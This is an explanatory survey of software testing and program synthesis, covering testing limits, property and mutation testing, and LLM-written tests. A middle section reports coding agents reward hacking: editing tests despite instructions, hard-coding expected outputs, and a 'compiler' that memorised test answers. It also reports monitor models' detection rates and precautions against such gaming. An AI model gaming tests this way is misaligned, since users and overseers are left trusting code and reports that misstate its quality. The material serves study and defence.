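A change in use can have the same effect even when no one intends harm. If a billing program mishandles 29 February, no sample of 2026 records will reveal the error, and the program will fail on a whole day's bills in 2028.

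For software that controls aircraft or reactors, the required number of failure-free runs is impractical. Supporting a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made the original argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

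The time needed for testing depends more on how many decisions a system makes than on how many hours it runs. By one calculation, a system that makes one decision a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each decision can be tested in a tenth of a second. Flight controls make ten or more decisions a second, so testers can't compress the time in this way.

Repairing each bug and testing again doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Their argument also applies to a controller that comes with a proof, since no feasible amount of testing could confirm that it fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. *Software Reliability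 and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Stronger tests from random inputs and planted faults

A property-based test generates inputs at random and checks that some property holds for each output. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) gives the example of sorting, where the property is that the result is in order. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, can try thousands of inputs. When one fails, it searches for the simplest input that causes the same failure. Because the library generates the inputs while the test runs, nobody can fit the code to them in advance.

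Like a postcondition, a property can be too weak. The testing agent's instructions in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) include a sample test for a square-root function, which squares the result and checks that it is close to the original number. A function that always returned the negative root would pass on every input. Random inputs can also miss rare cases. If a program for the maximum goes wrong only when its two inputs are equal, random pairs of 32-bit integers will expose the bug about once in four billion tries. Hypothesis therefore also tests edge cases deliberately.

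Differential testing compares the program with a reference program on the same inputs. The reference can be slow, and Gulwani, Polozov and Singh note that an inefficient program may be easier to write than a logical formula. Because the reference gives an expected output for every input, comparison with a trusted square-root function would expose the negative root. But the comparison also rejects correct outputs that differ from the reference's. If two routes across a map are equally short, a route planner that picks a different one from the reference fails the test even though its answer is correct.

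The two programs may also share mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool introduces small faults, called mutants, into the program and counts how many make at least one test fail. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes the absolute value by returning x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. A mutant changes the condition to x = 0, so the program returns −5 for 5. A test that checks only that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes, but any test with a positive number would fail.

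Mutation testing assumes that real bugs are small deviations from correct code, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. For example, changing x ≤ y to x < y in "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x" still gives the maximum for every input. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, therefore uses hand-picked mutants that are certain to break the property being tested. It uses them instead of code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, because higher coverage doesn't always mean that the tests find more bugs.

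By this measure, the benefit of properties varies a great deal:

- *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examined four software modules with 366 mutants. The property tests caught only three that the existing hand-written tests had missed, although each property test caught far more mutants on average than a hand-written one.
- In *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026), automatically generated properties beat two other sets of generated tests on one benchmark and lost to both on another.

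Those hand-written suites were large, with 1,708 tests touching one of the modules. Properties are more useful where few tests exist, as with newly generated code.

### Where the expected outputs come from

Language models now write many of the tests as well as the code. A model that writes a test has to decide what the correct output is, and a short request often doesn't settle that. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 small Python functions from brief requests, called tickets, and 30 of the functions had bugs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for them with different information each time:

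| What the test writer worked from | Buggy functions caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Ticket, with properties checked on random inputs | 28 |
| Ticket and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and the full rules, with one test per rule | 30 |

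Adding the rules made a very large difference, far more than doubling the number of tests, which made little. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers chose tickets that left out rules the checklist contained. When they deleted the validation rules from the checklist, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. Tests derived from requirements therefore have the same omissions as the requirements. On eight algorithmic tasks with clear descriptions, the models' code had no bugs for tests to find.

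A rule doesn't guarantee a good test either. For a function that splits a list into chunks, one rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The test writer tried 0, which the code handled correctly, and missed a bug at −1.

Without the rules, the test writer also invented requirements. On three further tasks, tests from the edge-case instruction rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests based on the rules. In one task, which was to convert a positive column number into spreadsheet letters, the test writer assumed that the function must report an error for 0, which the rules didn't require. On functions modelled on Python's standard library, the edge-case tests rejected correct code 68% of the time. Property tests had the same weakness, and 2 of 15 sets rejected a correct Roman numeral converter because they treated IIII as an error.

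Wrong tests do more harm when a model repairs the code until it passes them. One function had to format a duration and leave out units that were zero, so one hour should appear as "1h". The edge-case tests wrongly expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repairs moved the code towards that output.

Real projects are harder. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, built 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each task has one requirement in English, a correct implementation and a faulty one that passes the project's own test suite. It also has at least one alternative that differs from the correct implementation but still meets the requirement. Four coding agents saw the requirement and the correct implementation, and wrote checks along with the inputs to run them on. The results, from October 2026, were:

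| Agent's model | Rejected the faulty version | Rejected a correct version | Judged every version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The last column is an upper limit, since the checks were run on only a few versions of each program. A shortage of inputs explains a minority of the failures. Even when given inputs known to expose the fault, the checks by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still accepted about three quarters of the faulty versions they had missed before.

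Most of the agents' errors came from copying the code's behaviour instead of following the requirement. In a further experiment on 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed them the faulty implementation without telling them it was faulty. Claude Opus 5 then caught the fault in 33 tasks, down from 66, and its checks rejected the correct implementation in 31, up from 4. GPT-5.6-sol still caught 78 faults, but it rejected the correct implementation in 29 tasks. An agent that writes tests for its own finished code is in much the same position. Haeri and Ghelichi had their test writer work out the expected outputs without seeing the code, because a model that sees a bug tends to treat it as intended.

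## When the generator is optimised to pass the tests

A coding agent usually runs the tests, reads the failures and revises its program until everything passes. The user then relies on the same tests to decide whether to accept the result. But for any finite set of tests, there are many wrong programs that pass them all, and optimising only the test score does not steer the search away from them. Producing such a program is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

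### Why more search can make this worse

Suppose a tool generates candidate programs one at a time and returns the first that passes every test. If 3% of its candidates are correct and 1% are wrong but pass anyway, a quarter of the programs it returns will be wrong. Letting it generate more candidates makes it more likely to return a program but doesn't change this proportion.

When correct programs are out of reach, generating more candidates can make the result worse. Suppose no genuine attempt passes more than half of the tests, but 1% of candidates take a shortcut that passes nearly all of them. A tool that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will return a shortcut if any of its n candidates is one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 candidates and 95% for 300. With 10 candidates, the user will probably get an incomplete program and a test report that shows it is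 incomplete, whereas with 300 they will probably get a useless program that passes nearly all of the tests.

### Repairs that deleted the feature

Automated program repair had this problem years before language models could write code. The repair tool GenProg starts from a buggy program and a test suite that exposes the bug. It generates random patches that delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the program, favours those that pass more tests, and recombines them until one passes every test. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

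Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches for 55 bugs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the bugs, no patch gave correct outputs even on the tests that had accepted it, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The other 18 bugs had patches that gave correct outputs on the tests, but only two had patches that correctly fixed the bug. Of the 110 patches that gave correct outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to removing functionality. If a bug makes one test fail and few other tests exercise the same feature, deleting the feature makes the failure disappear. Some of the patches also introduced security vulnerabilities.

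Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for three, slightly better than GenProg. They also added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and reran GenProg, which then produced no patches. Better tests could stop the wrong patches, but GenProg could rarely build correct ones from the edits available to it.

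*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) cites a real case of the sorting loophole described earlier, in which GenProg's program returned an empty list.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second test suite to measure the problem. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small assignments from an introductory C course. The instructor had written one suite from the requirements, and a tool generated most of the other from a reference solution. GenProg used the instructor's tests to guide its repairs. Its median patch passed all of those tests but only 75% of the others (mean 68.7%). Patches were worse when GenProg had fewer tests to work with. When a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

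The students who wrote these programs could see how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, but not the tests themselves, and their own fixes overfitted about as much as GenProg's. Le, Thung and colleagues found that repair tools that use program synthesis instead of random search also produce overfitted patches, so the problem isn't specific to random search.

Language models can use tests simply by reading them in the prompt. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) gave five small models 148 hard Python tasks, with and without the tests in the prompt. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. With them, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, a range that includes prompts telling the models not to use the tests. Some of the improvement is probably legitimate, because tests supply details that a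 short request leaves out. But the study scored the answers with the same tests, so the higher figures don't show that the programs were more correct on other inputs.

### Features that work alone and fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares pass rates on visible and hidden tests for much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a specification in English, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature. The hidden tests, an average of 93 per task, mostly combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

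The experiments, published in May 2026, comprised about 2,000 runs with Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Almost all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

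Four programs show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that memorised answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same search, but the search tool kept the table because it had the higher visible score, as in the calculation above. A small gap doesn't show that a program is good, though, because a program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero.

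Additional search steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of graphics-processor code. After 10 steps, the share of tasks where the isolated piece ran faster was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where training a whole model was faster. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Not all of this difference is damaging reward hacking, because a real improvement to a small part may be too small to speed up the whole.

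### Is the gap reward hacking or ordinary bugs?

A programmer who had never seen the visible tests could also write a database whose features work separately but fail together. Zhao and colleagues found on inspection that most failures were of this ordinary kind and that deliberate exploits were rare. They say the agent that wrote the SQL database was not deliberately hacking. They defend the measure by arguing that the specification already demands every combination of features, so the hidden tests add no requirements and a genuine implementation would pass both suites.

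That argument shows that a program with a large gap is wrong, but not that optimising for the visible tests made it wrong. Some of their other results suggest that the tasks were simply hard. When they added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap barely changed on several tasks, and they concluded that those combinations were "genuinely difficult" to implement. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits this explanation.

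The defence is harder to apply to the compiler built under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench's tests, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from optimising for the visible ones. Nearly all of the gap comes from 61 hidden tests of whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, which its developers' own test suite didn't check. Rejecting invalid programs is part of the C language, but it isn't a combination of features that the visible tests cover.

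The SQL database is better evidence for the paper's claim. Its gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agents could see combined tests, so they could build the combinations but hadn't done so when the visible tests didn't cover them. This task has only 11 hidden tests, though, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. None of the published experiments includes a control group of agents with the specification but no visible tests, which would show how much of the gap comes from the hidden tests being harder.

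The gap is therefore better read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality than as a rate of cheating. That measure is enough for a user deciding whether to accept the code, but someone trying to improve the agent also needs to know what causes the gap, because protecting the tests won't help an agent that can't build the system.

### Can a second model catch it?

In *EvilGenie* (current version May 2026), Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a directory where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers compared held-out tests with a language model that read each finished program and judged whether it was a genuine solution. People then checked the flagged cases.

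Held-out tests were less reliable than one might expect at detecting programs that gamed the visible tests. Across three commercial agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three programs by Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) passed both the visible and held-out tests using rules of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. GPT-5, used as a judge, raised one false alarm on the problems with sound tests and missed no known case of gaming.

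This doesn't contradict SpecBench, because the two studies built their hidden tests differently. Gabor and colleagues held out a random part of the original tests, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests usually passed the hidden ones too. The judge's task was also easy, because the programs were short and there were only 12 true cases to find.

Models that monitor other models for cheating do worse on larger projects. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on changes to real software projects. The benchmark's tests were altered to contradict the written specification. For instance, a test might expect 5 where the specification requires 4. A program that follows the specification must then fail, so any pass shows that the agent cheated, either by breaking the specification or by tampering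 with the tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks drawn from real projects with one wrong expected value in the tests, and 2.9% of the corresponding contest problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases. Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want. That is fair when the agent reports the correction, but the instructions in these experiments forbade editing the tests.

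On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and explain any flawed test. In real projects, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. An option to hand the task to a human lowered it to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to this option. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised average cheating from 33% to 38% and the success rate on the original, possible tasks from 80% to 83%.

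Newer models cheat less often, but they still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the model was told not to cheat. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. *EvilGenie* also reports falling rates across successive Anthropic reasoning models, but its problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

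### Faulty tests in benchmarks and training data

Tests that reject correct programs also encourage cheating. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had such tests, for example tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. On these problems, the three commercial agents hard-coded expected outputs in 9 of 27 runs. On the other 145 problems, they hard-coded outputs or altered the testing procedure in 5 of 435 runs.

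Such tests are common in SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding agents. It has 500 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and a model's patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it did not request. The rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the human solutions from memory.

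OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

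Test suites can also have the opposite fault and accept wrong patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the result depends on the model as well as the tests. These figures count any patch that behaves differently from the human fix on some input, which may include valid alternatives. When only differences on inputs described in the bug report count, Sonnet 5.5's figure falls to 21.8%. Sonnet 5.5 was also shown part of the human fix, which a model in training would not see.

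Training data has the same weakness, because developers often train coding agents on earlier runs that passed the tests. Rajan examined 873 such runs from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open agent, and found that 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the task description. After review by language models, 6.9% counted as wrong fixes, including one that removed security checks from a login service. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. Rajan doesn't claim that this teaches models to cheat, and cites an experiment in which training with leaky tests changed held-out performance by only 0.2 points.

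Estimates for current models depend heavily on what counts as wrong. In November 2026, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a stated requirement, but successive model reviews confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and no person labelled the cases. Another audit of the same benchmark, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs, using different runs and a looser rule for confirming an error.

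Repairing the tests is difficult too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, but Rajan's attacks found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. When models wrote the repairs, 65 of 105 new tests rejected the correct reference patch. In one experiment, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 weak tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

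### A procedure for accepting the code

The measures that worked in these studies fit together as follows:

1. Keep the requirements where the generator can read but not edit them. Tell it to stop and report any test that contradicts them, and give it a way to hand the task to a person.
2. Make the visible tests read-only and grade the program with a clean copy. Block network access and remove later version history, which may contain the solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes both of these last two precautions in its own test runs.
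3. Write hidden tests from the requirements, with several features in each test, and include invalid inputs. Before relying on a test, run it on a program known to be correct and on one known to be wrong.
4. Keep the hidden results away from the generator. Once someone uses them to choose between candidates or to request another attempt, the tests have become part of the target and need replacing.
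5. Review the changes as well as the test report. Edits to test files, deleted features, large tables of constants and special treatment of particular inputs all deserve an explanation. A model can make the first pass, but a person should read the critical parts.

These precautions have drawbacks. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding all the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code for the specific test inputs. Nobody can read every line of a 110,000-line kernel, so checking programs of that size has to rely mostly on hidden tests. A machine-checked proof covers inputs that no test reaches, though optimising a generator to satisfy a proof checker likewise rewards it for finding flaws in the checker.

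## Searching for a program that meets a specification

The two main approaches to synthesising programs that return a result and stop are deductive and inductive. Deductive synthesis, the approach of Manna and Waldinger described earlier, extracts the program from a proof, so it never generates a wrong program. Inductive synthesis generates a candidate program from a few inputs, checks it against the whole specification and uses any failure to improve the next candidate.

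### Reading a program off a proof

For the maximum of x and y, the theorem to prove is that for all integers x and y there is an integer z such that

z ≥ x and z ≥ y and (z = x or z = y)

The proof tries particular values of z and keeps track of what is left to show:

1. Try z = x. The conditions z ≥ x and z = x hold immediately, which leaves only x ≥ y. So x is a correct output whenever x ≥ y.
2. That leaves the case x < y. Try z = y. The conditions z ≥ y and z = y hold immediately, and z ≥ x follows from x < y. So y is a correct output in this case.
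3. The two cases cover all inputs, which completes the proof. Together they form the program "if x ≥ y then x, otherwise y".

In *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (2024), Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning in the theorem prover Vampire. The prover assumes that no output is correct and looks for a contradiction. Whenever it finds an output that is correct under some condition, it stores the output and condition as a branch of the program, then assumes the condition is false and continues. It stops when the remaining conditions contradict each other. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) describes synthesis as an option that users can switch on.

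A proof can also produce a correct but useless output. One of the examples for Vampire is to find the inverse of x⁻¹y⁻¹, where x and y could be invertible matrices, for instance. The output (x⁻¹y⁻¹)⁻¹ is correct but only restates the problem. Users can therefore mark operations that the program must not use. With inversion marked, Vampire took 0.03 seconds to find yx, which needs one multiplication and no inversions.

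This version of Vampire's synthesis doesn't produce loops or recursion, which need a proof by induction. Manna and Waldinger specify the last element of a non-empty list as an element z such that the list is another list, possibly empty, followed by z. If the list has only one element, z is that element. Otherwise, we assume by induction that every shorter non-empty list has a last element. Removing the first element leaves a shorter non-empty list, whose last element is also the last element of the whole list. The program is therefore "if the list has one element, return it, otherwise return the last element of the rest". The two cases in the proof become a conditional, and the induction assumption becomes a recursive call. The recursion must end because the assumption covers only shorter lists.

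*Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms* (Waldinger, 2025) applies this method to a harder problem, unification, which makes two expressions identical by finding replacements for their variables. For example, replacing X with a and Y with b turns both f(X, b) and f(a, Y) into f(a, b). Manna and Waldinger derived a unification algorithm by hand in 1981, and the theorem prover Snark has now produced dozens automatically from one specification. This is useful because, as Waldinger notes, several widely used textbooks contain incorrect unification algorithms.

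He also acknowledges that deductive synthesis has had little impact on software engineering, although a NASA system used it to build software for the Cassini mission to Saturn. The method needs a complete specification and axioms for every concept in it. For unification, that meant writing a formal theory of expressions and substitutions before the proof could begin.

### Limiting the candidates with grammars and sketches

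Inductive synthesis needs fewer axioms but has to consider far more programs. According to Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, the best tool in 2017 for finding shorter versions of a given program could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. Finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a common checksum function, would have required exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³. Users therefore have to restrict the search.

In syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS), the user provides a specification and a grammar that defines the allowed expressions. A background theory, such as integer arithmetic, fixes the meaning of symbols like + and ≤. A grammar for the maximum might be:

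- E is x, y, 0, 1, E + E, E − E, or "if B then E, otherwise E"
- B is E ≤ E

The choice of grammar can determine whether a solution exists. Without "if", every expression in this grammar has the form ax + by + c. For such an expression to be at least x for all inputs, a must be 1 and b must be 0. For it to be at least y, a must be 0 and b must be 1. No expression can do both, so when a tool reports "no solution", the problem may be with the grammar rather than the specification.

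A grammar can also direct the search towards efficient programs. Alur and colleagues give the example of allowing only seven multiplications of smaller blocks in a matrix product, which forces the tool to rediscover Strassen's fast algorithm. Piskac describes a similar problem, in which the specification is a program that averages two 32-bit numbers using 64-bit arithmetic to avoid overflow. The desired program does the same with 32 bits:

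(x and y) + ((x xor y) shifted right by 1)

Here "and" and "xor" work on individual bits. Few programmers would think of this expression, but a tool can check that it always gives the same result as the longer program.

In sketching, the programmer writes a program with holes and a tool fills them in. In Sketch, a language similar to C, each ?? stands for an unknown whole number. Given "return ?? * x" and the requirement that the result equal x + x + x, the tool fills the hole with 3. The number can also select a piece of code, for example 0 for addition, 1 for subtraction and 2 for multiplication, so the tool can complete any sketch by choosing numbers. A sketch can be translated into a SyGuS problem by moving the code outside the holes into the specification and using the grammar to describe what may fill each hole.

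### Learning from counterexamples

Most inductive tools use a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Armando Solar-Lezama and others published the main ideas in 2006 and introduced the name in 2008. The loop has four steps:

1. Start with a small set of test inputs, which may be empty.
2. Find a candidate in the grammar that meets the specification on every input in the set. If there is none, report failure.
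3. Check the candidate against the specification on all permitted inputs. If it passes, return it.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the set and go back to step 2.

Step 3 usually relies on an SMT solver, a tool that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To check x + y as a candidate for the maximum, the solver looks for values that make x + y smaller than x, smaller than y, or different from both. For example, x = 1 and y = 1 give 2, which is different from both.

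One possible run for the maximum is:

| Candidate | Stored tests passed | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ 0 then y, otherwise x | 4 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x | 5 | none | | |

Alur and colleagues describe a run in which the tool tried the first four candidates and then the correct program. The fifth candidate is as short as the correct program, so another tool might well try it before the correct one.

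The expression x + y passed three tests, and the next candidate passed four, but both are wrong for infinitely many inputs. The solver proved that the last candidate has no counterexample.

Each counterexample eliminates every program that fails on the same input, as Solar-Lezama (2018) explains in *Introduction to Verified Functional Synthesis*. The input (0, 1) rules out x, but also 0, x + x, x − y and many other programs.

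For the maximum, each input has only one correct output, so the checker can return that output with each counterexample. A specification such as f(x) > x allows many outputs for each input, so the search has to check each candidate against the specification on the stored inputs.

A modified form of the loop also works when there is no formula, only a program that gives the right outputs, such as deliberately obscured code that someone wants to understand. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh describe a method from 2010 that finds two candidates consistent with the outputs seen so far, and an input on which they differ. It then runs the original program on that input to eliminate at least one candidate. For programs that manipulate bits, it took at most 25 such steps until all the remaining candidates behaved identically. The result still needs a final check, because the available building blocks may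 not be enough to express the correct program.

### How tools find the next candidate

Enumeration builds expressions in order of size, combining small ones into larger ones. To limit their number, it keeps only one expression from each group that gives the same outputs on all stored inputs. For example, after the counterexample (0, 1), x and 0 both give 0, while y and 1 both give 1, so the search keeps one from each pair. Discarding the others does not reduce the set of outputs the search can produce on the stored inputs, because the value of a larger expression depends only on the values of its parts. The next counterexample, (1, 0), gives the two expressions in each pair different values, so the search starts again. In the run by Alur and colleagues, the tool generated about 200 expressions, stored about 80 and sent only five to the solver. Enumeration needs a small grammar and a fast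 way to evaluate expressions, and it becomes impractical for long programs.

Constraint solving turns the choice of program into equations. Torlak gives the example of finding a number n such that shifting the bits of x left by n places multiplies x by 4. The test inputs 0, 1 and 2 give three equations:

- 0 shifted by n is 0
- 1 shifted by n is 4
- 2 shifted by n is 8

The first holds for every n, so it doesn't narrow down the value, but either of the others gives n = 2. The same method can find whole expressions if further unknowns determine which operations feed into which others. In one run for the maximum, the solver's second candidate was "if x ≤ x then y, otherwise x", which always returns y, and its third was correct. This approach requires translating every operation into the solver's logic and limiting program size.

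Random search starts with an arbitrary expression and repeatedly replaces a part of it. It always accepts a change if the new expression fails no more tests than the old one, and sometimes accepts a worse expression so that it doesn't get stuck. Suppose the expression "if x ≤ 0 then y, otherwise x" fails two of six tests, and a change would make it fail three. With the settings used by Alur and colleagues, the search accepts that change with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The method needs tests on which partly correct programs score better than bad ones, and it can't show that no solution exists.

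A version space is a compact representation of all the programs that fit the examples. Version spaces suit programming by example, and FlashFill uses them. If an output consists of three pieces and there are ten ways to produce each, a version space stores 30 options instead of the 1,000 programs they can form. A second example removes the options that don't fit it. Version spaces work well when the tool can reason backwards from an output to the possible inputs of an operation. If joining two non-empty strings produced "abc", they must have been "a" and "bc" or "ab" and "c". But infinitely many pairs of integers add up to 7. Designers therefore choose operations that have few possible inputs for each output.

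A language model can propose a whole program from the text of the specification, without a grammar or a translation into logic. It can also use familiar solutions that an enumerative search would take a very long time to reach. But its proposals may be wrong or repetitive, and its failure to find a program doesn't show that none exists.

### What the loop guarantees

If the checker is sound and covers every permitted input, any program that CEGIS returns belongs to the grammar and meets the specification on all those inputs. If an exhaustive search finds no candidate that works on the stored inputs, no program in the grammar meets the specification, because a correct one would have worked on those inputs.

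If each step finishes, the loop stops when the number of candidates is finite, because every round eliminates at least one. It also stops when the number of inputs is finite, because every counterexample is new. If both are infinite, trying candidates in order of size will still find a correct program if one exists, as long as there are finitely many candidates of each size. If no correct program exists, the loop may run forever.

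Solar-Lezama gives the example of finding a constant c such that x ≠ y + c for all integers x and y. No such constant exists, because for any c one can choose x = y + c. But each counterexample eliminates only one constant. For example, the pair x = 0, y = 0 rules out only c = 0. After any finite number of counterexamples, some constant still fits them all, so the loop never stops. With 32-bit numbers it would stop, but only after more than four billion rounds.

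According to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), always choosing the smallest available counterexample doesn't change which programs the loop can synthesise. The result doesn't cover how quickly the loop finds them.

The checking step may not finish either. Whether a recursive program meets a logical specification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine it in every case. Many tools, including Sketch, therefore check only bounded inputs, such as small numbers or short lists.

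A bounded check can accept a wrong program. For example, if the specification asks for the maximum of x and y, and the checker tries only 0 and 1 for each input, the loop could return the wrong program "if x ≤ 0 then y, otherwise x", because it is correct for all four pairs. A bounded check proves a program correct for inputs within the bound, but for other inputs it provides only the kind of evidence that testing does. If the bound applies only to the inputs and no candidate passes within it, then no candidate is correct for all inputs, because such a program would also be correct within the bound.

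### How language models compare with dedicated tools

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared two language models with dedicated synthesis tools in March 2026. The models were GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Three of the four groups of tasks involved programs or parts of programs:

- SyGuS problems, where the dedicated tool was the SMT solver cvc5.
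- Unfinished protocols for coordinating several computers, where the tool PolySemist had to fill in missing conditions and actions.
- Recursive functions on lists and trees, where the tool Cataclyst completed a sketch.

The table gives the number of tasks solved and, in brackets, the average time per solved task:

| Tasks | Dedicated tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 SyGuS problems | 137 (1.8 s) | 143 (28.7 s) | 96 (27.8 s) |
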